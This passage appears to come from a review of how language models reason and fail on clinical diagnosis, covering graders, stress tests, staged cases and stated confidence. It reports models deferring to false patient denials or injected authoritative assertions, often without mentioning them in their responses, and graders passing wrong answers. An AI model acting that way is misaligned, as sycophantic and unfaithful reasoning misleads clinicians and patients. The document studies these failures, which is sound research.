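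Some of GPT-4o-mini's polish may have come from its instructions. The researchers told it to act as a senior diagnostician, think aloud and write a rich, educational narrative. They also showed it a sample answer about a tumour of the spleen that explicitly expresses confidence in the diagnosis. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B received only the basic request. When it missed the diagnosis, its explanations often became visibly worse, with marks of 0.25 for depth of justification, whereas GPT-4o-mini's marks for that quality never fell below 0.50. The researchers attribute the difference to how developers trained the two models, but the study cannot separate the effects of training and prompting.

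The marks for communication and diagnostic precision had a correlation of 0.482. Ajmal M. and colleagues take this as a sign that good writing is an unreliable guide to correct medicine, which is fair, because differences in one ranking account for only about 23% of the differences in the other. But the correlation is positive, meaning that better-written answers tended to contain better diagnoses. This counts against the idea that wrong answers read better than right ones. The raters may have contributed to the correlation, because someone who has just marked a diagnosis as wrong may judge its presentation more harshly.

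### Missing information and complicated patients

Level 3 cases are hard because they lack the best clues, unlike the case of a patient with three interacting diseases, where the doctor has too much to sort out. Without those clues, there may not be enough information for anyone to reach the correct diagnosis. Ajmal M. and colleagues do not report how doctors did on the same versions, so it is unclear how much of the decline was avoidable. For some of these cases, the right answer may have been that several diseases were possible. Choosing one anyway is a fault, but a different one from mishandling a complete chart.

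More information did not always help. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B reached the correct diagnosis on at least one version of 92.5% of the cases, but on only 77.5% of the full accounts. The researchers call this a "hidden knowledge paradox" and suggest that long narratives distracted the model. They may be right, but the model also had more chances to succeed with five attempts at a case than with one.

GPT-4o-mini gave 86 wrong diagnoses, and in 68.6% of them a program found the correct disease somewhere in the reasoning. The same was true of 44.0% of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's 100 wrong diagnoses. The researchers argue from this that GPT-4o-mini often erred by failing to commit to the right answer. But the prompt had asked for three to five candidate diagnoses, and the program counted a disease that the model listed and promptly dismissed the same as one it nearly chose. The 68.6% figure is better evidence that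 in about two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's errors, a clinician who read the whole answer would have come across the right disease.

The researchers also tried GPT-5.1-chat in a pilot alongside these two models from 2024, but left it out because it declined to write out its reasoning step by step. More recent models still lose accuracy when the task gets harder. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, which came out that summer. Their average accuracy on medical exam questions was 82.3% with the answer options and 50.9% without them. Some of that drop may come from questions that make little sense without their options. Even with options, every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for exam preparation, than on questions from the US licensing exam. The study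 measured correctness rather than writing quality, so it cannot show whether the newer models' writing gets worse by less than their accuracy does.

### Automated graders and known failures

Automated graders also passed wrong answers in cases other than the newborn's. Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 failed answers that experts had marked 0.25 or lower, and had four models grade them. Each grader received the full case, the marking rubric, the answer and the correct diagnosis. A mark of 0.75 or higher counted as a pass.

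| Grader | Failures with a valid grade | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |

The 142 failures include wrong diagnoses, poor arguments and poor presentation. As a grader, GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning (weighing one possible disease against another). Given the correct answer, it usually caught a diagnosis that did not match, but it rarely caught a poor argument. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did badly on both, passing 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

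As in the newborn case, the researchers suspect that fluent writing swayed the graders, but some of their data does not fit that explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B passed every answer that the experts had failed for poor communication. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's 100% approval rate is also hard to interpret, because a grader that passed any text would have the same rate. In a separate comparison, it gave its own answers an average of 0.882, while the other graders gave them 0.786, so leniency towards its own style may have contributed. Testing the effect of fluency would require giving a grader the same wrong answer in both good and bad prose.

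All four graders are small models from 2024 or early 2025. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, to check free-text answers against an answer key, and the percentages in the table should not be applied to graders of that kind. The percentages are still a good reason to check any automated grader against human experts before relying on its marks.

### Right and wrong answers side by side

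*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of the logic behind right and wrong answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 open-ended diagnostic questions adapted from the US medical licensing exam and examined 100 of its explanations. They found false logic in 65% of the explanations for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. Explanations for wrong answers averaged 0.82 errors, compared with 0.11 for right answers.

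A reader who could spot all the false logic in GPT-4's explanations could better judge which answers are wrong. GPT-4 answered between 72% and 78% of the questions correctly, depending on the prompt. At 77% accuracy, an answer has a 23% chance of being wrong before anyone reads the explanation. That chance rises to about 52% if the explanation contains false logic and falls to about 11% if it does not. Savage and colleagues likewise describe the explanations as helpful to the reader but no guarantee.

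False logic is not quite the same as incoherence, since an explanation can follow a mistaken idea consistently to the end.

Two February 2023 studies of the original ChatGPT seem at first to disagree about coherence. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, found a logical explanation in all 189 of ChatGPT's answers to one set of exam questions, whether the answer was right or wrong. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, found that the explanation agreed with the chosen answer in 99.1% of accurate responses but only 85.1% of inaccurate ones.

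The results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Gilson and colleagues recorded only whether an answer's logic was clear, a yes-or-no judgment they call a "crude metric". An explanation can have clear logic and still support the wrong option. They found a clearer difference between right and wrong answers in the use of outside knowledge, meaning facts that the question did not supply. In the first part of the exam, such facts appeared in 92.9% of right answers and 48.4% of wrong ones. In the second part, the figures were 89.8% and 62.8%.

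Kung and colleagues also counted "insights", which had to be new, not obvious and valid. Right answers contained 0.458 insights per answer option and wrong answers 0.199. Because insights had to be valid, wrong answers were almost certain to contain fewer. The team concluded that ChatGPT's errors came more from missing information and indecision than from overcommitment to a wrong option. This finding about indecision is the closest any of these comparisons comes to addressing hedging, but none of them counted hedges. The physicians also judged each answer's accuracy before judging whether its explanation agreed with it, so they knew which answers were wrong.

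Gilson and colleagues came close to testing difficulty and coherence together. One of their two question sets had difficulty ratings from a commercial question bank. On its basic science part, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 64% on the easiest questions to zero on the nine hardest. But they rated explanations only for the other set, so their results cannot show whether the explanations stayed logical as the questions got harder.

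Later exam studies mostly also find that ChatGPT's explanations agree with its answers more often when the answers are right. *How does ChatGPT-4 preform on non-English national medical licensing examination?* reports 85% agreement for GPT-4's right answers and 59.5% for its wrong ones on the Chinese licensing exam. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Chinese Postgraduate Examination for Clinical Medicine* reports 100% and 50%, but these figures are hard to reconcile with its overall figure of 90%, because it counts 113 wrong answers and 52 right ones. *ChatGPT’s performance in German OB/GYN exams* also found that right answers contained more insights for their length.

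Studies disagree on whether ChatGPT always gives a logical explanation. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* reports that every model it covered except MedAlpaca gave a logical explanation for its choice. But *Utility of ChatGPT as a preparation tool for the Orthopaedic In‐Training Examination* found logical reasoning in only 67.6% of ChatGPT's answers. Different questions or stricter raters could explain the difference, but a measure that varies this much is a weak basis for comparing right answers with wrong ones.

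### Length as a warning sign

There is more recent evidence on the length of models' reasoning than on its coherence. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1, found that reasoning averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones. It proposes a practical threshold of 5,000 characters, below which an answer is more likely to be right. The reported statistics imply that one of the two groups had only about seven answers, presumably the wrong ones, so the threshold is based on very little data.

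*Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests for LLMs, found the same tendency across reasoning models of different sizes and from different developers. But in *MedReflect* (2025), right and wrong answers had almost the same average length on two standard medical question sets. Wrong answers were longer on two biology sets, and right answers were longer on a genetics set.

Harder questions tend to lead to longer reasoning, so length may reflect a question's difficulty more than the prose. *Medmarks* also counts everything the model generates, most of which a clinician may never see.

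Extra reasoning does not reliably help with difficult cases. In the spine surgery study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81.56 without extended reasoning and 80.79 with it, a difference well within the spread of the scores. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) tracked quality as a model's reasoning grew longer. Over the first four steps, the hallucination score fell slightly, from 0.123 to 0.113. Beyond the sixth step, it reached 0.392, and the answer score dropped from 0.872 to 0.656. The paper recommends a limit of about four steps, although case difficulty may again explain part of the decline.

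The same paper describes a group of failures in which the reasoning looks right but rests on invented medical knowledge, and calls these the hardest to detect. They are good examples of plausible but incorrect output, but they do not show that such reasoning looks better than the reasoning behind correct answers. Bolla and colleagues cannot settle that either, because they compared right and wrong answers on faithfulness.

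### How far the evidence supports each claim

The best support for the claim that writing quality falls less than accuracy comes from one model's results in CLExEval on cases with missing clues. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's weaker explanations suggest that the pattern varies between models. The spine surgery scores add little support, since DeepSeek-R1's readability and diagnosis scores fell by almost the same small amount on difficult cases. It is still unclear whether the pattern holds for the models that clinicians use in 2026, or for patients whose charts are complete but complicated.

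The evidence from these studies suggests that wrong answers are less coherent than right ones, and none of the studies supports the opposite claim. Wrong answers contained more false logic, and their explanations fit the answers less well. This evidence comes mostly from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as they were between 2022 and 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes that readers can see. A proper test would ask clinicians who do not know the diagnoses to rate only the coherence of right and wrong answers from one current model to equally hard cases.

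A wrong answer can mislead a clinician without reading better than a right one. Savage and colleagues found no false logic in the explanations for 35% of the wrong answers they examined.

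## How stress tests expose errors that ordinary tests miss

A model's answer can be wrong even when a clinician finds no fault in its logic. Researchers can sometimes expose such errors with a stress test, in which they change the case in a controlled way and ask the model again. The answer should stay the same if they change only an irrelevant detail, such as the order in which the patient tells the story, but it should change accordingly if they alter relevant clinical facts, such as by making a high potassium level normal. An ordinary exam asks each question once, so a model can score well either by working out the answer or just by recognising a familiar question.

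### The flip rate

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong after the change. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, define it as

flip rate = answers that turn from right to wrong ÷ answers that were right at first

Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 cases right. A researcher rewrites every case in a patient's own words, and the model now gets 6 of those 40 wrong, a flip rate of 15%. But it corrects its answers on 4 of the 10 cases it first got wrong. Its total falls from 40 right answers to 38, so its accuracy drops by only four percentage points. Reporting either figure without the other would mislead readers.

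Chance inflates the flip rate, as it may have inflated the scores in Bolla and colleagues' deletion test. A model that guessed at random among five options would "flip" on 80% of its correct answers even if the question stayed the same. If 4 of the 40 right answers also turned wrong when the researcher repeated the original questions, the rewriting would explain only about two of the six flips.

A low flip rate can mislead too. A model that recommended a chest X-ray for every patient would never flip.

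### Removing the right option

One stress test changes a question's answer options but not its description of the patient. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". In the paper's example, the replaced option was "Reassurance". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered both versions of each question and wrote out their reasoning each time.

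All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The flip rate, the share of originally right answers that became wrong, must therefore have been at least 6/63 (about 10%) for DeepSeek-R1 and 26/55 (47%) for Llama-3.3-70B. Both rates could be higher, because some answers may have changed from wrong to right.

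Bedi and colleagues take the drop in scores as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built for reasoning, lost the least, which fits that view. But choosing "none of the other answers" requires rejecting every other option, which is harder than spotting the best one. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how far a sound reasoner's score would have dropped.

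*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) compares models with physicians on questions that exploit the Einstellung effect, in which someone applies a habitual solution to a problem that it doesn't fit. Models from the o1, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families did poorly compared with the physicians. This comparison is stronger evidence that the models rely on pattern matching than a drop in their scores alone would be.

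In May 2026, a larger study varied both the number of wrong options and the ways to abstain. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models on three sets of questions. The hardest set came from JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are real cases published in the JAMA journals. Each extra wrong option lowered accuracy. The researchers then removed the right answer and put an abstention in its place. With three wrong options beside it, GPT-5.2 chose the abstention at these rates:

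| Wording of the abstention | How often GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | About 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

When "None of the Above" was the correct answer, GPT-4o chose it 30% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four options. GPT-5.2 chose it more often, but picked a wrong option in the remaining cases.

Some of the decline down the table may come from the literal meaning of "I don't know." If a model identifies the right diagnosis and detects that it is missing from the list, that reply is inaccurate, though still safer than a wrong diagnosis.

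The 50% figure also needs some caution, because Guo and colleagues do not describe having a clinician check their edited questions. Bedi and colleagues dropped about a third of their questions after a clinician checked the same kind of edit. If some of Guo and colleagues' questions had another defensible answer, GPT-5.2 was not wrong to choose it.

Guo and colleagues call the difference between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit", and report that it grows with model size. Part of that growth follows from how the deficit is defined. A tiny model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on both measures, so its deficit is zero even though it shows no humility. As a model gets better at recognising right answers, the deficit grows unless its abstention rate rises just as fast.

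When the researchers offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the Above" and explained when to use each, the models on average chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases and wrong options in 52% to 71%, depending on the question set. Merely offering "I don't know" had an inconsistent effect on wrong choices, although the paper's summary states that it increases them. For GPT-5.2 answering directly, wrong choices rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA.

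The researchers consider this reluctance to be built into the models and hard to remove by rewording the instructions. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It describes BODHI, a framework by Maximin Lange and colleagues that encourages models to hedge and seek more context. With BODHI, the rate at which one model asked a suitable clarifying question rose from less than 8% to 97%, and another model's rate rose from zero to about 74%. Asking a question differs from declining to answer, and Lange's team has tested BODHI only on written cases, but the results suggest that design can change this behaviour considerably.

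### A patient who denies drinking

Real patients don't describe their symptoms the way exam questions do. In a study that appeared in June 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote each case in a clean form and a stressed form. Some stressed versions added irrelevant detail or emotional language, or jumbled the order of events. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers tested four frontier models (GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) and three smaller or compressed Qwen models.

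Everyday language caused the frontier models few problems. In one case, a patient worries at length about hair loss and a scraped knee and mentions a sudden stabbing chest pain in passing. The correct answer identifies the chest pain as the most urgent problem. On 40 tasks of this kind, each of the four models changed its answer on only 2 of the 39 tasks it had first answered correctly.

The models had more trouble when the patient's account contradicted the findings. In one case, a patient firmly denies drinking alcohol, but the blood tests point to alcohol-related liver injury. Gamma-glutamyl transferase, a liver enzyme that heavy drinking raises, is at 890 units per litre, many times the normal level. The ratio of AST to ALT, two other liver enzymes, is about 2.7, and a ratio above 2 is typical of alcohol injury. GPT-5 made the right diagnosis from the clean version, but when the stressed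 version added the denial, it accepted the denial and dropped the diagnosis.

In five of the 40 cases, including this one, GPT-5 was the only one of the four frontier models to reverse a correct judgement. The contrast between GPT-5 and the other models is weaker in the full results.

| Model | Right on clean version | Turned wrong | Turned right | Right under stress | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
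| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, medically trained | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 50.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest flip rate of the four frontier models, but Qwen3-Max had a larger net loss of right answers. Fourteen of GPT-5's answers changed between right and wrong, nine for the worse and five for the better, for a net loss of four. All six of Qwen3-Max's changes were for the worse. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time for GPT-5 and about 3% of the time for Qwen3-Max. The evidence that contradictions lowered overall accuracy is therefore stronger for Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek did better under stress than without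 it.

Shen and colleagues blame GPT-5's reversals on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may teach a model to be agreeable, and Guo and colleagues offer the same explanation for the failure to abstain. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval led people to accept more wrong answers, which makes this explanation plausible. But neither of the newer studies compared a model before and after such training.

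Qwen3-8B was right on 26 of the stressed cases, but the version with extra medical training was right on 20. This result comes from one model and one mix of training data, so it does not show that medical training generally makes models less stable.

The paper also warns that a low flip rate can hide a collapse in ability, citing the compressed Qwen3-32B as an example. This model scored poorly at picking out relevant facts from noisy accounts, and the researchers conclude that it was making no judgements rather than stable ones. The warning is sound, but the model is a weak example because it gave the right answer in 37 of the 40 stressed contradiction cases, more than any frontier model except DeepSeek.

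### One misleading sentence

A wrong diagnosis in a patient's record can pass from one note to the next until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, September 2026) tested how a single misleading sentence, added after the options of 8,627 medical questions, affects a model's answer. One version of the sentence gave invented evidence for a particular wrong option, and another only asserted that the same option was correct.

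The bare assertion misled all three of their models more often than the invented evidence did, and the models' responses mentioned it less often. The last two columns of this table come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

| Model | Wrong option chosen after invented evidence | Wrong option chosen after bare assertion | Responses that omitted the evidence | Responses that omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
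| R1-14B (2025) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

R1-14B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, answered 47% of the questions correctly when they had no added sentence. Its accuracy fell to 20% when the added sentence contained invented evidence and to 13% when it contained an assertion.

GPT-5.4 was the most resistant of the three, but it still chose the asserted wrong option about half the time. Among its responses that did not mention the assertion, 61% chose the wrong option, compared with only 2% of those that did not mention invented evidence. When a response doesn't mention the misleading sentence, a clinician can't tell from the response whether that sentence affected the answer.

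The assertion's effect depended heavily on its stated source. For GPT-5.4, an assertion attributed to an authority made the wrong option 71 points more likely, compared with 53 points for one with no particular source and only 4 points for one attributed to the patient. GPT-5 did defer to the patient who denied drinking, but that test involved a different kind of claim. Patients know whether they drink, so a denial is relevant evidence even when it is false, whereas they have no special knowledge of which exam option is correct. GPT-5.4 is also a newer model than GPT-5.

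The case of the newborn in Senegal may be a real example. If the models saw the other hospital's mistaken referral diagnosis, they were given an assertion from a medical authority, which is the kind of assertion that swayed GPT-5.4 most.

Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B gave the wrong answer without mentioning the sentence that had misled it, to find out when that sentence took effect. They cut each chain at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. The wrong answer typically became as likely as not about 35% of the way through the chain when the sentence contained invented evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. False evidence may shape the reasoning early, while an assertion takes effect near the end. But the study did not compare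 these chains with ordinary reasoning, and R1-14B may reach many of its answers late anyway.

The full chain of thought made misled answers easier to detect. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of clean answers, a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, detected 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers from the chain of thought but only 23% from the final response. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the detection instructions after studying the same data. They are also less relevant to clinicians who use frontier models, because the developers of those models usually withhold the full chain of thought.

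### Information released in stages

A doctor rarely has all the facts at the start. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, adding information as each case progressed. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, answered questions about the differential diagnosis (the list of plausible diseases), then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

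The models' failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%, but TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that they got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when given comprehensive information. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too soon.

The 80% failure rate makes the models' weakness look much larger than it is, because the study counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of ten candidate diseases correctly 85% of the time would get the whole list right only about 20% of the time, a failure rate of 80%. Across all types of question, the models' average accuracy was between 81% and 90%. They were still weaker at differential diagnosis, where the study's statistical model put accuracy about 21 points lower than on the final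 diagnosis.

Listing every plausible disease is also a different task from naming the one the patient has, so the study does not isolate the effect of missing information. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (2025) comes closer to isolating it, because the models had to name the main diagnosis at every stage of 104 difficult cases. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, was right in 42.2% of cases after the history and physical examination and in 54.5% after basic laboratory and imaging results. The other models also improved with more information. A comparison with doctors is needed to judge whether the low early scores reflect poor reasoning or a lack of information.

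Brodeur and colleagues compared an LLM with attending physicians in an April 2026 paper in *Science*, and the LLM did better. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians who did not know which answers came from the LLM graded its diagnoses in 76 emergency cases. At triage, when the least information was available, the LLM named the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians. This result doesn't contradict Rao and colleagues, because a list can contain the right disease and still omit others that a doctor should consider. But it is evidence against a general claim that LLMs can't cope with incomplete information.

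In both of those staged studies, the researchers decided what the model would see. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, July 2026) instead required 32 models to request information about 20 complex blood-cancer cases. Each model started with a short description of the patient and could request one further item at a time, such as a blood count or biopsy, before committing to a diagnosis and treatment plan. This happened over three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the choice of long-term treatment.

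The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that guide treatment became available. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The differential diagnosis was the weakest part, as in Rao and colleagues' study, and scored on average 23 points below the diagnosis itself.

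The written reasoning was much better than those scores would suggest. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 1,008 pieces of reasoning from the 17 models that showed their full chain of thought. It found errors in 89 of them (8.8%), and few of those errors were invented facts. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5, had errors in 1.7% of their reasoning, compared with 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. These low rates are evidence that current models don't routinely fill their reasoning with fabrications and contradictions.

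The count excludes wrong diagnoses, missed findings and incomplete investigation because the study measured those separately. An LLM did the counting, and its developer also made two of the three models with the lowest rates. Even so, the results suggest that many failures came from tests the models never requested. A sentence-by-sentence check would not reveal these or other omissions.

Models with better reasoning scores also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56). This agrees with the older evidence from GPT-4 and again does not support the idea that wrong answers read better than right ones.

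### Limits of the method

A changed answer is an error only if the altered case still has the same right answer, and Shen and colleagues' published sample cases don't always meet that condition. One pair is meant to test whether a patient's sex, age and job affect the answer. The first patient is a 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing sensation in his chest that lasts ten minutes. The second is a 68-year-old female cleaner who complains mainly of itchy feet and says her chest felt "a bit tight". A doctor might reasonably respond differently to those symptoms regardless of the patient's sex, age or job.

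Another pair may help explain why DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to extract more information from emotional accounts than from plain ones. To match the answer key, the model must report breathlessness, but only the emotional version mentions it. According to the paper, only the stressed version of each contradiction case contains the contradiction, but in its printed example, about a patient with diabetes, both versions do. Readers therefore can't tell whether the contradiction or the chattier wording caused the flips.

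Inventing evidence creates a similar problem because new clinical facts can change which answer is best. Linzmayer and Elhadad's bare assertion is a cleaner test because it adds no medical content.

Small samples limit what a good result can show. If a model doesn't flip on any of 40 cases, its true flip rate could still be as high as about 7%, or one case in 14, which would be far too high for a tool that clinicians use every day.

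Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but free text needs a grader, and automated graders have passed many wrong answers in other studies. Shen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader and compared its marks with those of two senior clinicians on a sample of answers. Agreement was good (a weighted kappa of 0.78 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Their score for extracting information is harder to trust. The formula as printed cannot exceed about 3.3, even for a perfect one-word answer, yet the paper reports an average of 6.53 for GPT-5 on one set of unaltered cases. The researchers must have rescaled the score without saying so. In Rao and colleagues' study, medical students marked the answers, with one student per answer.

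The results also go out of date. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones in the tests by Rao and colleagues and by Braitsch and colleagues, so a flip rate from 2025 is a poor guide to a model released in late 2026. Researchers can repeat the test on newer models, but they can't reuse the same cases indefinitely, because developers may train on public cases, knowingly or not. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested may already have been trained on the published cases they used. Shen and colleagues and Braitsch and colleagues avoided this problem by writing new cases, but sharing those cases will make them less useful for testing future models.

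None of these studies tested its models in a clinic, and Shen and colleagues say such a study would be needed to find out whether their scores predict what happens to patients. The number of errors in practice would depend heavily on how often patients contradict their test results. If GPT-5's flip rate of 27% held in practice and patients contradicted their results in 5% of consultations, the contradiction would turn a right answer wrong in at most 1.4% of all consultations. If they did so in half of all consultations, the figure could reach 14%. A doctor who doubts the answer can also ask the patient again about drinking, which none of these tests allowed.

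## Whether confident wording says anything about correctness

Clinicians seldom have time to alter a case and ask the model again. They usually read one answer, and the quickest clue to its reliability is how confident its wording is. This clue helps only if wrong answers are worded less confidently than correct ones. Most models tested on clinical tasks show little difference in confidence between the two, though a few do better. The newest models vary in how readily they decline to answer.

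### Wording, percentages and internal probabilities

A model's certainty can appear in its wording. For example, "this is a pulmonary embolism" sounds surer than "a pulmonary embolism is possible". It can also appear as a stated percentage, usually because the prompt included a request for one, or in the probabilities the model computes for every possible next word as it writes. Clinicians normally see the wording and sometimes a percentage, but they don't see the next-word probabilities unless the developer exposes them.

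A model writes "85% confident" as it writes everything else, by predicting what comes next, so the number may not match its internal probabilities. Those probabilities apply to words, not diagnoses. A model that strongly favours a heart attack may divide the probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", leaving both with moderate values. A word's probability can also overstate the model's support for a diagnosis. After four paragraphs in favour of duodenal atresia, "duodenal" may have a probability near 100% simply because the preceding text leaves little else to write.

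Hedging words are hard to convert into numbers. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, ranked common hedging phrases and mapped them to probabilities. Their scale describes radiologists' reports, so it does not show how often a diagnosis is right when an LLM calls it "likely", which would have to be measured for each model.

In some cases, hesitation and error go together. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes a scan showing acute appendicitis. GPT-5's reasoning wavered between two kinds of intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides into another, then moved to Crohn's disease, and finally returned to intussusception, this time of the small bowel, which was wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, ruled out five alternatives and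 gave the right diagnosis without wavering. A reader of both chains of thought could have guessed which to trust. But the team chose this case to illustrate Gemini's progress, and a clinician who saw only GPT-5's final diagnosis might have missed the hesitation.

### How much a confident tone should reassure

An invented example shows what a confident tone is worth. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and that it sounds confident in 97% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a confident answer is wrong is

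(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.97 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.968 = 9.8%

The chance of error was 10% before the clinician noticed the confident tone, so they learned almost nothing from it. If the model sounded confident in only 30% of its wrong answers, the same tone would be much more reassuring. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 answers.

| | Confident in 95% of wrong answers | Confident in 30% of wrong answers |
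|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 873 | 873 |
| Confident and wrong | 95 | 30 |
| Hedged and right | 27 | 27 |
| Hedged and wrong | 5 | 70 |
| Chance that a confident answer is wrong | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 16% | 72% |

The two columns differ only in how confident the model's wrong answers sound, since its correct answers sound equally confident in both.

If harder cases raised the share of wrong answers from 10% to 40%, a confident answer would be wrong 39.5% of the time in the left-hand column and 17% of the time in the right-hand one. Confident wording that a clinician has learned to trust on routine patients can therefore mislead them on difficult ones, even if the model's wording has not changed.

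### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers check stated confidence in two ways. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

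ECE = Σ (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

A score of zero is perfect. Some tests use a variant that squares the gaps before averaging, so that large gaps count for more. Scale AI reports a measure of this kind for Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of 2,500 hard questions, using each model's stated confidence.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and a value of 1 means a single cut-off can separate all the right answers from all the wrong ones.

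A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The two invented models below each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly.

| Stated confidence | ECE | How often a right answer has the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 50% |
| 99% on right answers, 90% on wrong ones | 18.8 points | 100% |

A calibration test would favour the model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer, even though that confidence doesn't help identify the 20 wrong ones. The other model is badly overconfident about its errors, giving them 90% confidence, but a clinician who learned to recheck anything below 95% would catch them all. Its expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how the answers are grouped. It is 18.8 points if the 90% and 99% answers are in separate groups, and 17.2 if they are combined.

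### Stated confidence when models are right and wrong

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier. They took 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, for a total of 1,965. For each question, the models chose an answer and gave each of the four options a confidence score, with the scores adding up to 100%.

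The models' stated confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Averaging the individual figures in the paper gives slightly lower values, 74.4% and 72.8%, but almost the same gap. These five models show how much the pattern varied.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
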